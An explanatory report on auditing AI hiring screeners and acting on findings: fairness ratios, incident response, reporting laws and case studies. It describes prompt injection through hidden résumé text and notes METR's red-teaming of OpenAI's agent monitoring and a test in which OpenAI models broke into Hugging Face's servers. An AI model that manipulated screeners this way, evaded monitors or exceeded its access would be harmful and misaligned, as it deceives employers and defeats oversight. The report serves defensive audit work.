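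In symbols, the company proves that it knows secret parameters w such that C(x, w) = y, where C is the circuit, x is the input and y is the score. Other researchers have used related methods to verify fairness metrics from encrypted records.

The main practical obstacle is the computation required. For a small credit-risk model with 7,800 parameters, Scaramuzza and colleagues needed about 0.7 seconds to generate a proof, roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model. Checking the proof took 0.15 seconds. Generating a proof for an image model with 3.5 million parameters took about 8 seconds, but large language models have billions of parameters. One technique that needs less computation, but checks only a sample of the work and gives a weaker guarantee, took 22 seconds to produce a single token (a word or part of a word) with a model of 7 billion parameters.

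The proof also establishes only the statement the company chose to prove. A valid proof that the approved model gave an applicant 64 points wouldn't show that 64 was a fair score, that the résumé text was complete or that a recruiter reviewed the rejection. Converting a model into a circuit involves rounding, which can change results by up to 0.1%, enough to move a score of 69.95 past the threshold of 70. The proof can't show that the live system uses the approved model, so the company would still have to close the deployment integrity gap by other means.

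Zero-knowledge proofs therefore suit narrow questions about a particular decision, when the auditor can't see the model and needs evidence that anyone can check later. They don't replace bias tests or penetration tests.

### How one audit can change another's result

A successful attack can invalidate a correctly calculated fairness result by concealing part of the gap between groups. Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply through the screener in a later period, and it advances 300 men and 196 women. The rates are 30% and 24.5%, and the impact ratio of 0.82 passes the four-fifths rule. A security auditor then discovers that eight of the women advanced only because of hidden text. Without them, the women's rate is 23.5% and the ratio is 0.78, which fails the rule.

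Eight women are 1% of those who applied, so the example doesn't require an unusual amount of cheating. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* also found that the use of hidden text varied across demographic groups. The effect on scores is less predictable. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that self-promotional text with no new qualifications reliably improved applicants' rankings when candidates were similar and few used it. When candidates differed in quality, it helped less on average but sometimes lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one. A fairness auditor should therefore request a search for hidden text before relying on selection rates.

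A compliance audit can also change how the other auditors interpret their results. The fairness auditor's original ratio of 0.77 came from six months of office applications and, according to the record, a single prompt. But the compliance auditor might find in the change log that someone replaced the prompt on 1 April.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 150 of 500 (30%) | 112 of 400 (28%) | 0.93 |
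| April to June | 150 of 500 (30%) | 72 of 400 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Whole period | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 184 of 800 (23%) | 0.77 |

The ratio of 0.77 would then apply to neither prompt, and the employer would have good reason to examine the new one first. The security auditor would also need to know which prompt the 200 attempts had tested and who had been able to change it.

None of this would be possible without the change log. Other missing logs would also limit what auditors could establish. If the employer had deleted the scores of rejected applicants, the fairness auditor could only calculate a range of possible ratios, as with the New York applicants whose sex was unknown. Without the relevant logs, the security auditor could show that hidden text works but not whether anyone had already used it, and the compliance auditor couldn't tell whether recruiters had skipped a weekly review or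 just failed to record it.

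## How an audit finding should lead to incident response

An organisation that receives an audit finding has to check whether the problem has already harmed anyone, limit further harm and remove the cause. Security teams call this work incident response. They developed it for break-ins and outages, so it needs some changes to handle problems such as a biased score or a missing notice.

### The path from intake to closure

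The table shows how the employer with the invented résumé screener could organise the work.

| Step | What happens | Owner | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Someone logs the finding and when the employer learned of it | Response coordinator | Dated entry in the list of findings |
| Confirmation | An analyst repeats the test or calculation | Analyst who did not build the screener | Repeated result, or reasons for rejecting the finding |
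| Classification | The team decides whether it has a flaw, a hazard or evidence of an incident | Coordinator and legal counsel | Provisional label, with a review date |
| Severity | The manager grades the harm | Manager of the affected process | Grade, number of people and what they lost |
| Containment | Staff limit the harm while the cause remains | Manager with authority to stop the screener | Logged change, with its start time |
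| Search for people affected | An analyst goes through past decisions and logs | Head of recruitment | List of people and dates |
| Notification | The employer tells whoever needs to know | Legal counsel | Notices, or written reasons for sending none |
| Corrective action | Engineers or managers remove the cause | Whoever controls the faulty part | Documented change |
| Retest | A tester repeats the original test and adds new ones | Auditor, or someone else independent of the fix | Result against the original criterion |
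| Closure | A manager reviews the evidence | Senior manager outside the team that made the fix | Signed decision, with any remaining risk |

The steps can overlap or change order. If the screener seemed to be leaking applicants' addresses, the employer should disconnect it from the database before anyone grades the finding. The label is provisional because a search of old records can show that a flaw has already caused an incident. The intake date matters because some legal deadlines start when an organisation learns the facts.

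The employer also needs to separate the people who fix a problem from those who declare it solved. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out a similar division for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Under the code, these developers assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A small employer may not have enough staff for this, but it can at least ask an outside auditor to do the retest.

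### The bias finding

An analyst checks the impact ratio of 0.77 by recalculating it from the decision records, then calculates it separately for each opening and month. Suppose the ratio fell from 0.93 to 0.60 after the prompt changed on 1 April. The gap between groups also appears within each opening. For the months after the change, z is about 4.1, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The employer should now treat the finding as a suspected incident, because the screener rejected 328 women under the new prompt. It can contain the harm by pausing automatic rejections and having recruiters read every application, about ten a day. A company with thousands of applications a day might restore the old prompt instead. A pause would be harder to justify if the only evidence were a low ratio among 20 men and 20 women.

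The employer then reviews past rejections. An analyst uses the old prompt to rescore all 678 people the screener rejected between April and June, with several runs for each, and recruiters read the résumés that now pass. Rescoring only the women would miss any men wrongly rejected under the new prompt. It could also be unlawful, because the employer would be giving people a second chance based on their sex.

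If women had kept advancing at their earlier rate of 28%, 40 more would have reached a recruiter. Nobody can tell from that figure which women they were, so the recruiters have to decide each case. They can offer an interview to anyone who should have advanced or, if the job is gone, consider that person for the next opening. The employer should keep the original scores, which may become evidence in a lawsuit. The software company has to find out whether its other customers received the same prompt.

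A retest that relied only on outcome data would be slow. Even if the next three months repeated the January to March results, with a ratio of 0.93, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 1.15 and still include 0.80. The tester can get evidence faster by running matched résumés and the archived applications through the corrected screener.

### The vulnerability

The security auditor's planted text moved a weak résumé above a stronger one in 6 of 200 attempts. Nobody has shown that a real applicant did this, so the finding starts as a vulnerability rather than an incident. While the software company works on its filter, the employer can show recruiters the text the screener extracted from each résumé. The extraction program ignores colour, so hidden words are visible there.

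The analyst also searches the stored résumés for earlier exploitation. Suppose 18 of the 1,800 contain hidden text. The analyst removes it and scores them again, and four that had passed the threshold of 70 fall below it in every run. The hidden text probably got those four applicants through, so the employer now has an incident as well as a vulnerability. A recruiter should still read the four résumés before rejecting anyone, since a person who hid a list of skills may have those skills.

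The software company should warn its other customers and the owner of the language model, and agree with the auditor on what counts as fixed. If the target is a success rate below 0.5%, the tester needs about 600 independent attempts without a success. Some attempts should use new wording, since engineers could block the original texts without fixing the weakness.

### The missing notices

The employer's HR systems manager has already changed the recruitment software so that applications from the outside job board trigger the email. To retest it, someone submits applications through the board and checks the mail log. Only about 15 applications a month come from that board, so the employer can check every one for the next month.

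The look-back covers the 90 applicants who got no notice and anyone who applied through the board before the audit period began in January. Legal counsel has to establish whether the notice was required by law or only by the employer's policy. A late notice can't give applicants back the chance to ask for another selection process before the screener scored their applications, but the employer could offer those it rejected a review by a recruiter.

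### Why fixing an AI system differs from patching software

A conventional patch changes a known piece of code, and engineers can usually predict which functions it affects. A new sentence in a prompt or a new version of the model, however, can change scores on résumés that have nothing to do with the finding.

Rolling back to an earlier version is often the fastest fix, but it restores any flaws the newer version had removed. A software company that uses another company's language model can restore an old version only if the model's owner still offers it.

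Changing the threshold is just as quick. Lowering it from 70 to 65 would send more women and more men to recruiters, so the ratio might barely change. In the US the employer can't set a lower threshold for women alone, because Title VII has prohibited different cut-off scores by sex or race in employment tests since 1991.

The most dependable fix for a security flaw is usually to restrict what the system can access. If the screener can no longer reach the applicant database, for example, it loses any feature that needed that access.

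A filter that flags hidden text in résumés may create a new fairness problem. Suppose 1% of 10,000 résumés contain hidden text, and the filter flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest. It would flag 90 résumés correctly and 198 wrongly. If the employer automatically rejected every flagged applicant, more than two thirds of those rejections would be unfair. Wrong flags might also be more common in one group, such as people who use a particular résumé template.

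Retraining can address a cause inside the model, but here only the model's owner can do it. It takes longer than the other fixes and may change behaviour that nobody meant to change. After any of these fixes, the tester should therefore repeat tests that the screener had passed as well as the one it failed.

### Legal duties to report

Most reporting laws apply to incidents rather than audit findings, and each covers only some companies. The state deadlines in the table come from Levi and colleagues, and the EU AI Act deadlines come from Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

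| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Developers of the most capable models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | Developers of the most capable models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California | Developers of the most capable models | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
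| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that the incident happened. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some of its duties start a year later. The state laws don't cover the invented employer or software company, and the findings about the screener are far less serious than the incidents that usually trigger these laws. California's definition, for example, centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

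Article 20 of the **EU AI Act** comes closest to a duty that an audit finding alone could trigger. A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must also inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. The software company should therefore save a copy of the screener before it tries any fixes.

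A serious incident can be a death or serious harm to health, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 is narrower than the Act's wording on fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, only significant, large-scale interference with rights is reportable, and discriminatory recruitment software is one example. An indirect causal link is enough, so the software company couldn't avoid reporting just because a recruiter made the final decision. One employer's 328 rejected women might not count as large-scale, but the total could be much higher if other customers used the same prompt.

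The draft is not binding. The Commission consulted on it until 7 November 2025, but *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, noted after the Act was amended in July 2026 that the final version was still unpublished. Guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72 is due by 2 September 2027.

The European Union's July amendments postpone Article 20 and the rules that define high-risk systems, but Articles 72 and 73 keep their original date of 2 August 2026. For recruitment software, the postponement lasts until December 2027. Read literally, the law already requires providers to report serious incidents, but only for a category of system whose definition does not yet apply. A provider of recruitment software could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report before December 2027. Even after that date, versions already on the market may be exempt.

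A company that builds both a general-purpose model and the system based on it generally sends the reports to the EU's AI Office. The hypothetical software company, which rents its model from another company, would send them to a national authority.

Tests can also cause incidents, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

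The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may apply to the vulnerability. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The auditor's six successes wouldn't count as active exploitation, but the cases of the four applicants in the log search might. The screener may be exempt if customers use it only through a website.

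**Colorado**'s original AI Act contained a duty that fitted the bias finding well. It required developers to disclose known discrimination risks to the state's Attorney General and to deployers within 90 days of discovery, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces that Act and contains no duty to report discrimination to the state. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

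Developers still have part of their duty to inform deployers. They must describe a system's known limitations and risks, and notify deployers within a reasonable time if these change. If the software company confirmed that its prompt disadvantaged women, it would probably have to tell the employer. The employer would have to send each rejected applicant an explanation within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review if commercially reasonable. Applicants can still sue under the state's discrimination law, and a contract can't make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

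Many audit findings therefore trigger none of these reporting duties. These findings include a low impact ratio at a US employer, a vulnerability that nobody has exploited, and a missed notice that only company policy required. Other laws may still apply. For example, if planted text had exposed applicants' personal data, the employer would have to check the rules on data breaches.

### Playbooks and finding states

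Where no law sets a deadline, the organisation has to set its own. A playbook is a written plan for a particular kind of incident, listing who does what and who can order disruptive measures. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate AI playbooks for deployers and providers. A deployer might disable the affected application or disconnect a compromised service. A provider might return to a model version known to be safe, revoke access, stop customers from training the model further, or restrict what an agent can do.

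The proposal came from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among the paper's priorities. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, and they could benefit if organisations followed the paper's advice. The case for playbooks is still plausible, because current practice is fragmented and sometimes improvised. The paper recommends simulating an attack to test whether staff know who is allowed to shut a system down.

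These playbooks are for security incidents, so the employer would need its own version for bias. It should decide in advance who can pause automatic rejections, what evidence justifies a pause, and how recruiters would handle the extra work. The contract with the software company should set deadlines for sharing logs and fixing flaws, since the employer can't inspect the prompt or repair the filter itself.

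An incident response playbook doesn't guarantee that anyone finishes the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes giving each audit a formal status with consequences. The proposed audits would test whether researchers at AI companies understand work that AI systems did for them, but the statuses could be adapted to audits of deployed systems.

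| Status | Consequence in the proposal | Possible use for the screener |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | No required action | The notice control works for every job board |
| Conditional pass | A manager must fix the gap by a deadline | Notices fail on one job board |
| Failure | Releases that depend on the work stop, and an executive owns the fix | The new prompt disadvantages women |
| Unable to assess | The same restrictions as a failure, until the audit meeting takes place | The employer can't produce the scores of rejected applicants |
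| Appeal pending | Existing restrictions stay in force | The software company disputes the cause |
| Remediation verified | Auditors have checked the fix, and the restrictions end | The corrected prompt passes its retest |

Under the proposal, a unit responsible for repeated failures, or for failures in critical systems, would lose its permission to release new work and have to roll back affected releases. The proposal forbids punishing the individuals who took part in an audit, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

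"Unable to assess" may be the most useful status for deployed systems, because it means a company would gain nothing by withholding records. "Remediation verified" prevents a manager from closing a finding just because an engineer has made a change. But stopping a system after every failed criterion would be too severe when the evidence is a ratio from a small sample. An employer that adopted the scheme should confirm a finding before imposing restrictions.

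Nobody has yet tried the scheme. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a first trial in which the company would respond to findings but make no binding commitment to stop work. Such a trial could improve the grading, but it wouldn't show whether a company would delay a profitable release.

### Whether a disparity is an incident

People disagree about whether the employer should log an incident as soon as it sees a low impact ratio. The argument for doing so is that applicants have already lost opportunities, and the screener may reject hundreds more while the employer waits for proof of discrimination. The employer also has most of the evidence, so applicants can rarely prove discrimination themselves.

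The argument against treating every impact ratio below 0.8 as an incident is that a low ratio doesn't establish a cause. Under that rule, more than half of the published New York audits would contain at least one incident, and investigators would have little time for the serious cases. A company that had to report every low ratio might also stop measuring them.

Labeling the finding a "suspected incident" resolves most of this disagreement, because the employer can preserve records and contain the harm without admitting that it broke the law. The label needs a deadline, for example 30 days, by which someone must confirm the incident or explain the gap, so that the employer can't leave the finding under investigation indefinitely. In the example, the evidence for an incident became strong once the analyst found the gap within each opening and traced it to the new prompt.

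### Early disclosure and legal privilege

People in security have long disagreed about when to disclose a flaw. Publishing the six planted texts at once would let applicants copy them before the developer had improved its filter, but keeping quiet would leave other employers using a weak screener without knowing it. The usual practice of telling the developer first and publishing later reduces both risks, especially if the developer warns its customers immediately. AI flaws complicate this because a filter may never block every wording, so the auditor and developer should agree on a publication date rather than wait for a complete fix.

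The case for delaying disclosure is much weaker for bias than for security flaws. Applicants can't exploit the news that a hiring screening tool disadvantages women, and early notice may help people challenge a rejection while the job is still open. A short delay to check the calculation is reasonable, but a longer one mostly protects the employer.

Employers also worry that whatever they write down will help someone sue them. Legal privilege keeps certain confidential communications between clients and lawyers out of court, so companies often hire investigators through their lawyers. But in the US, privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and a company can lose it by sharing the advice with outsiders. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs an investigator's report on a data breach that the bank's lawyers had commissioned, partly because the bank would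 have needed a similar report anyway.

Managers may investigate more candidly if legal privilege lets a lawyer advise them in private. But if the employer keeps everything confidential, the screener's other users can't learn from the investigation. Gekker and colleagues suggest anonymised reports, legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and a dedicated centre for sharing information about AI incidents. They expect companies not to take part if doing so creates disproportionate legal or commercial risks.

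An employer can reduce the conflict by writing two documents. The first would contain the versions, test results, dates and fixes, and the employer could share it with the software company and other affected organisations. The second would contain the lawyers' advice on liability. A clear table with a ratio of 0.60 would still be more useful to a plaintiff than raw data, but the employer needs that table to fix the screener, so its lawyers shouldn't keep it from the engineers.

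### How incidents set the scope of the next audit

Once the incident is closed, the coordinator should pass the cause, the people affected and any remaining doubts to whoever plans the next audit. The new prompt caused the bias, so the next auditor should examine how the software company approves prompt changes and whether it first tests them on matched résumés. The missing notices are a reason to check every outside job board, and the log search is a reason to test hidden lists of skills as well as planted instructions.

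Past incidents help auditors choose what to examine, and they help most when failures are rare. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen items an auditor must examine to find at least one failure. If 25% of prompt changes caused a problem, examining nine would be enough for a 90% chance of finding a problem. If 5% did, the auditor would need to examine 45, more than a small company may make in a year. An auditor who starts with changes like the one on 1 April may find a problem sooner.

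The auditor should still choose some items at random, because incidents reveal only the failures that somebody noticed. The auditor should keep the results of the random and targeted checks separate, since combining them would exaggerate how often the system fails. Some closed findings should also be retested, because a later model update can undo a fix.

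## What organisations did after adverse findings

There is little evidence on how often an audit finding leads to a fix. The largest relevant study covers news reports of AI incidents, most of which probably didn't begin with an audit. More detailed evidence comes from a few systems that someone tested, changed and retested.

### Responses reported in the news

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three databases for *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor supplied 7,027, and the rest came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. The researchers took the first news article linked from each entry and used a language model to list what anyone had done in response to the incident. The model found no response in 2,803 articles.

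The model sorted the responses in 6,893 of the remaining articles into 32 types, with up to five types per article. The types form eight categories, which extend an earlier MIT list of safeguards that had no separate place for lawsuits, fines or denials. The table gives the results for the OECD's monitor and combines some of the categories.

| Category | Examples | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
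| Operational processes | Investigations, audits, monitoring | 30% |
| Transparency and accountability | Incident reports, appeals, support for users | 26% |
| Legal and regulatory action | Lawsuits, prosecutions, fines | 15% |
| Governance, and technical and security measures | Ethics boards, content filters | 15% |
| Restrictions on the system, and financial and market measures | Switching off a feature, compensation | 12% |
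| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act | 1% |

The proportions in the other two databases are similar. When articles are counted instead of responses, 30% to 43% of the classified articles mentioned an investigation, depending on the database. Between 34% and 45% mentioned action by a court, the police or a regulator, and 20% to 25% mentioned a restriction on the system. Only 3.3% to 4.4% mentioned avoidance or denial.

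The low figure for denial doesn't show that organisations usually accept responsibility, because reporters can quote a company that denies causing harm but rarely write about one that ignores a complaint. News reports probably also overstate the share of legal action, since lawsuits are public and engineers make most fixes in private. Some of the model's labels are also wrong or doubtful. It labelled one article as denial because an executive had told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you."

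The study also counts promises the same as completed actions. The news site CNET told its staff that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by the next month it was reportedly preparing to start again. Popchanovska and colleagues don't try to measure whether any response reduced harm. Their figures therefore describe what reporters write about after an incident, and can't show what share of problems organisations fix.

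A company can act on a problem while denying it, as OpenAI did in 2023 when Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the law, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored the service that spring after correcting several of the violations the authority had identified.

### Testing face-analysis software twice

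In May 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. Their audit, *Gender Shades*, found that all three products were least accurate on darker-skinned women. They sent each company the results in December 2017, with the other companies' names removed, and published everything about seven weeks later.

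Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups, defined by sex and by lighter or darker skin.

| Company | In the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
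| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, far more than for any other group. The companies could reduce the large gaps of 2017 quickly once they made it a priority, so the gaps were not due to a technical limit.

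The evidence that public naming caused the improvement is weaker. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of the three named companies a year earlier, as one would expect if naming works. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The three named companies also received their results privately before publication, so the study can't separate the effect of being told about a problem from that of being named in public. Naming several competitors at once may have added pressure, since each company could see that its rivals might fix the problem first.

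The second audit also helped check the companies' claims about their own fixes. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only answers for which its software reported at least 99% confidence. The independent researchers measured 17.0%.

The improvement applied to one narrow task. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms, including ones that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. To improve its data, IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use.

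### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's city government checked its system for bias before relying on it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published an analysis of the system in 2025. Its reporters had previously found that Rotterdam had never tested a similar model for bias against vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its own model.

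Amsterdam's Smart Check model predicted which applications for welfare benefits needed investigation. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which directly stated sex or ethnic background. According to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, an employee then checked the model's label. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home, so a mistaken flag could be distressing even if the applicant eventually got the money.

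The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to measure fairness by the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants.

The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Another measure gave the opposite result, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Of the flagged Dutch applicants, 39.6% had done nothing that needed investigation, compared with 33.3% of the flagged non-Dutch applicants.

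The city tried to correct the bias by changing the weight of each past case in the model's training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among cases that caseworkers had considered worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and details correlated with a non-Western nationality.

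The reweighting worked on the earlier applications, where the model now wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the existing disadvantage for full-time parents grew, as did the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

In mid-2023 the city began a pilot in which the model assessed every new application, this time with real consequences. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had hoped for fewer investigations that found more errors, but the number of investigations rose and the share that found a problem barely changed.

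In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the model. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The reporters relied on totals the city calculated for them, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

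Stopping was probably easier because the city had set its goals in advance and the model was still in a pilot. Ending the pilot did not make the investigations fair, because caseworkers choosing whom to investigate without the model had also wrongly selected women more often than men.

### Changing what a model predicts

Amsterdam changed the weights, but the model still predicted whether a past caseworker would have considered an application worth investigating. The city acknowledged that these judgements were partly subjective. If caseworkers had been more suspicious of some groups, the model could learn the same bias.

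*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and support from nurses. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and US hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. It therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed, even though it predicted costs fairly accurately. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

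The researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tested a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, so it doesn't show how soon hospitals adopted the new version or whether more Black patients received extra care.

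The developer could change the target because hospitals already record chronic illnesses. Amsterdam would have needed to know which applications contained errors, and it could learn that reliably only by investigating randomly chosen people as well as those who looked suspicious. For the invented résumé screener, the equivalent change would be to have the prompt ask whether applicants have the skills the job needs, instead of how closely they resemble the employer's past hires.

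### Comparing the cases

A more recent example comes from security. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published by the research group METR, reported weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it had extended this monitoring, though some changes were already under way during the review.

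| Case | Who could stop the system | Was the finding public? | Did anyone retest? | Did anyone identify the people harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Each company | Yes, with the companies' names | Yes, outside researchers | No, the audits used a set of test photographs |
| Amsterdam | The city | Partly in 2023, in detail in 2025 | Yes, the city in its pilot | No search reported |
| Health-care algorithm | The developer and each hospital | Yes, without the developer's name | Yes, the developer with the researchers | No search reported |
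| OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI | Yes, in summary | Not METR | No harm reported |

In all four cases, an organisation that built or used the system decided what to do about the findings. Italy's order to OpenAI suggests that an outside authority can get a fast response, but only if it uses its powers, which New York City rarely did under its hiring law.

The evidence on whether publicity prompts organisations to act is mixed. The face-analysis companies improved their systems after researchers named them, but the developer of the health-care algorithm cooperated with researchers who did not name it. Amsterdam shelved its model more than a year before the detailed reporting appeared. However, reporters had requested the city's files in January 2023, so officials knew during the pilot that it was under outside scrutiny.

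The argument for retesting is stronger, because new tests changed the conclusion twice. IBM's improvement was much smaller than the company had reported, and Amsterdam's correction worked on old applications but not on new ones. An organisation could miss both problems if it retested a fix only on the data used to develop it. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that statement.

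None of the four accounts mentions a search for people already harmed, although one should take place before a finding is closed. The face-analysis researchers could hardly have done this, because they had no records of how customers used the software. But Amsterdam knew whom it had investigated during the pilot, and hospitals could have recalculated the scores of patients they had passed over. Either may have searched without publicising it.

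Four cases can't establish how often organisations act on findings, or which of these conditions makes them act. The systems, harms and countries differ, and nobody knows what the organisations would have done without an audit. The cases are also well known partly because something changed, so a company that received a bad result in private and ignored it would not appear in the table.

A better study would follow every finding from a fixed group of audits, including those the organisations rejected, and retest each one after a set period. The UK data protection regulator's audits of recruitment software suppliers would be a suitable group, because the suppliers accepted recommendations, but that does not show that they carried them out.
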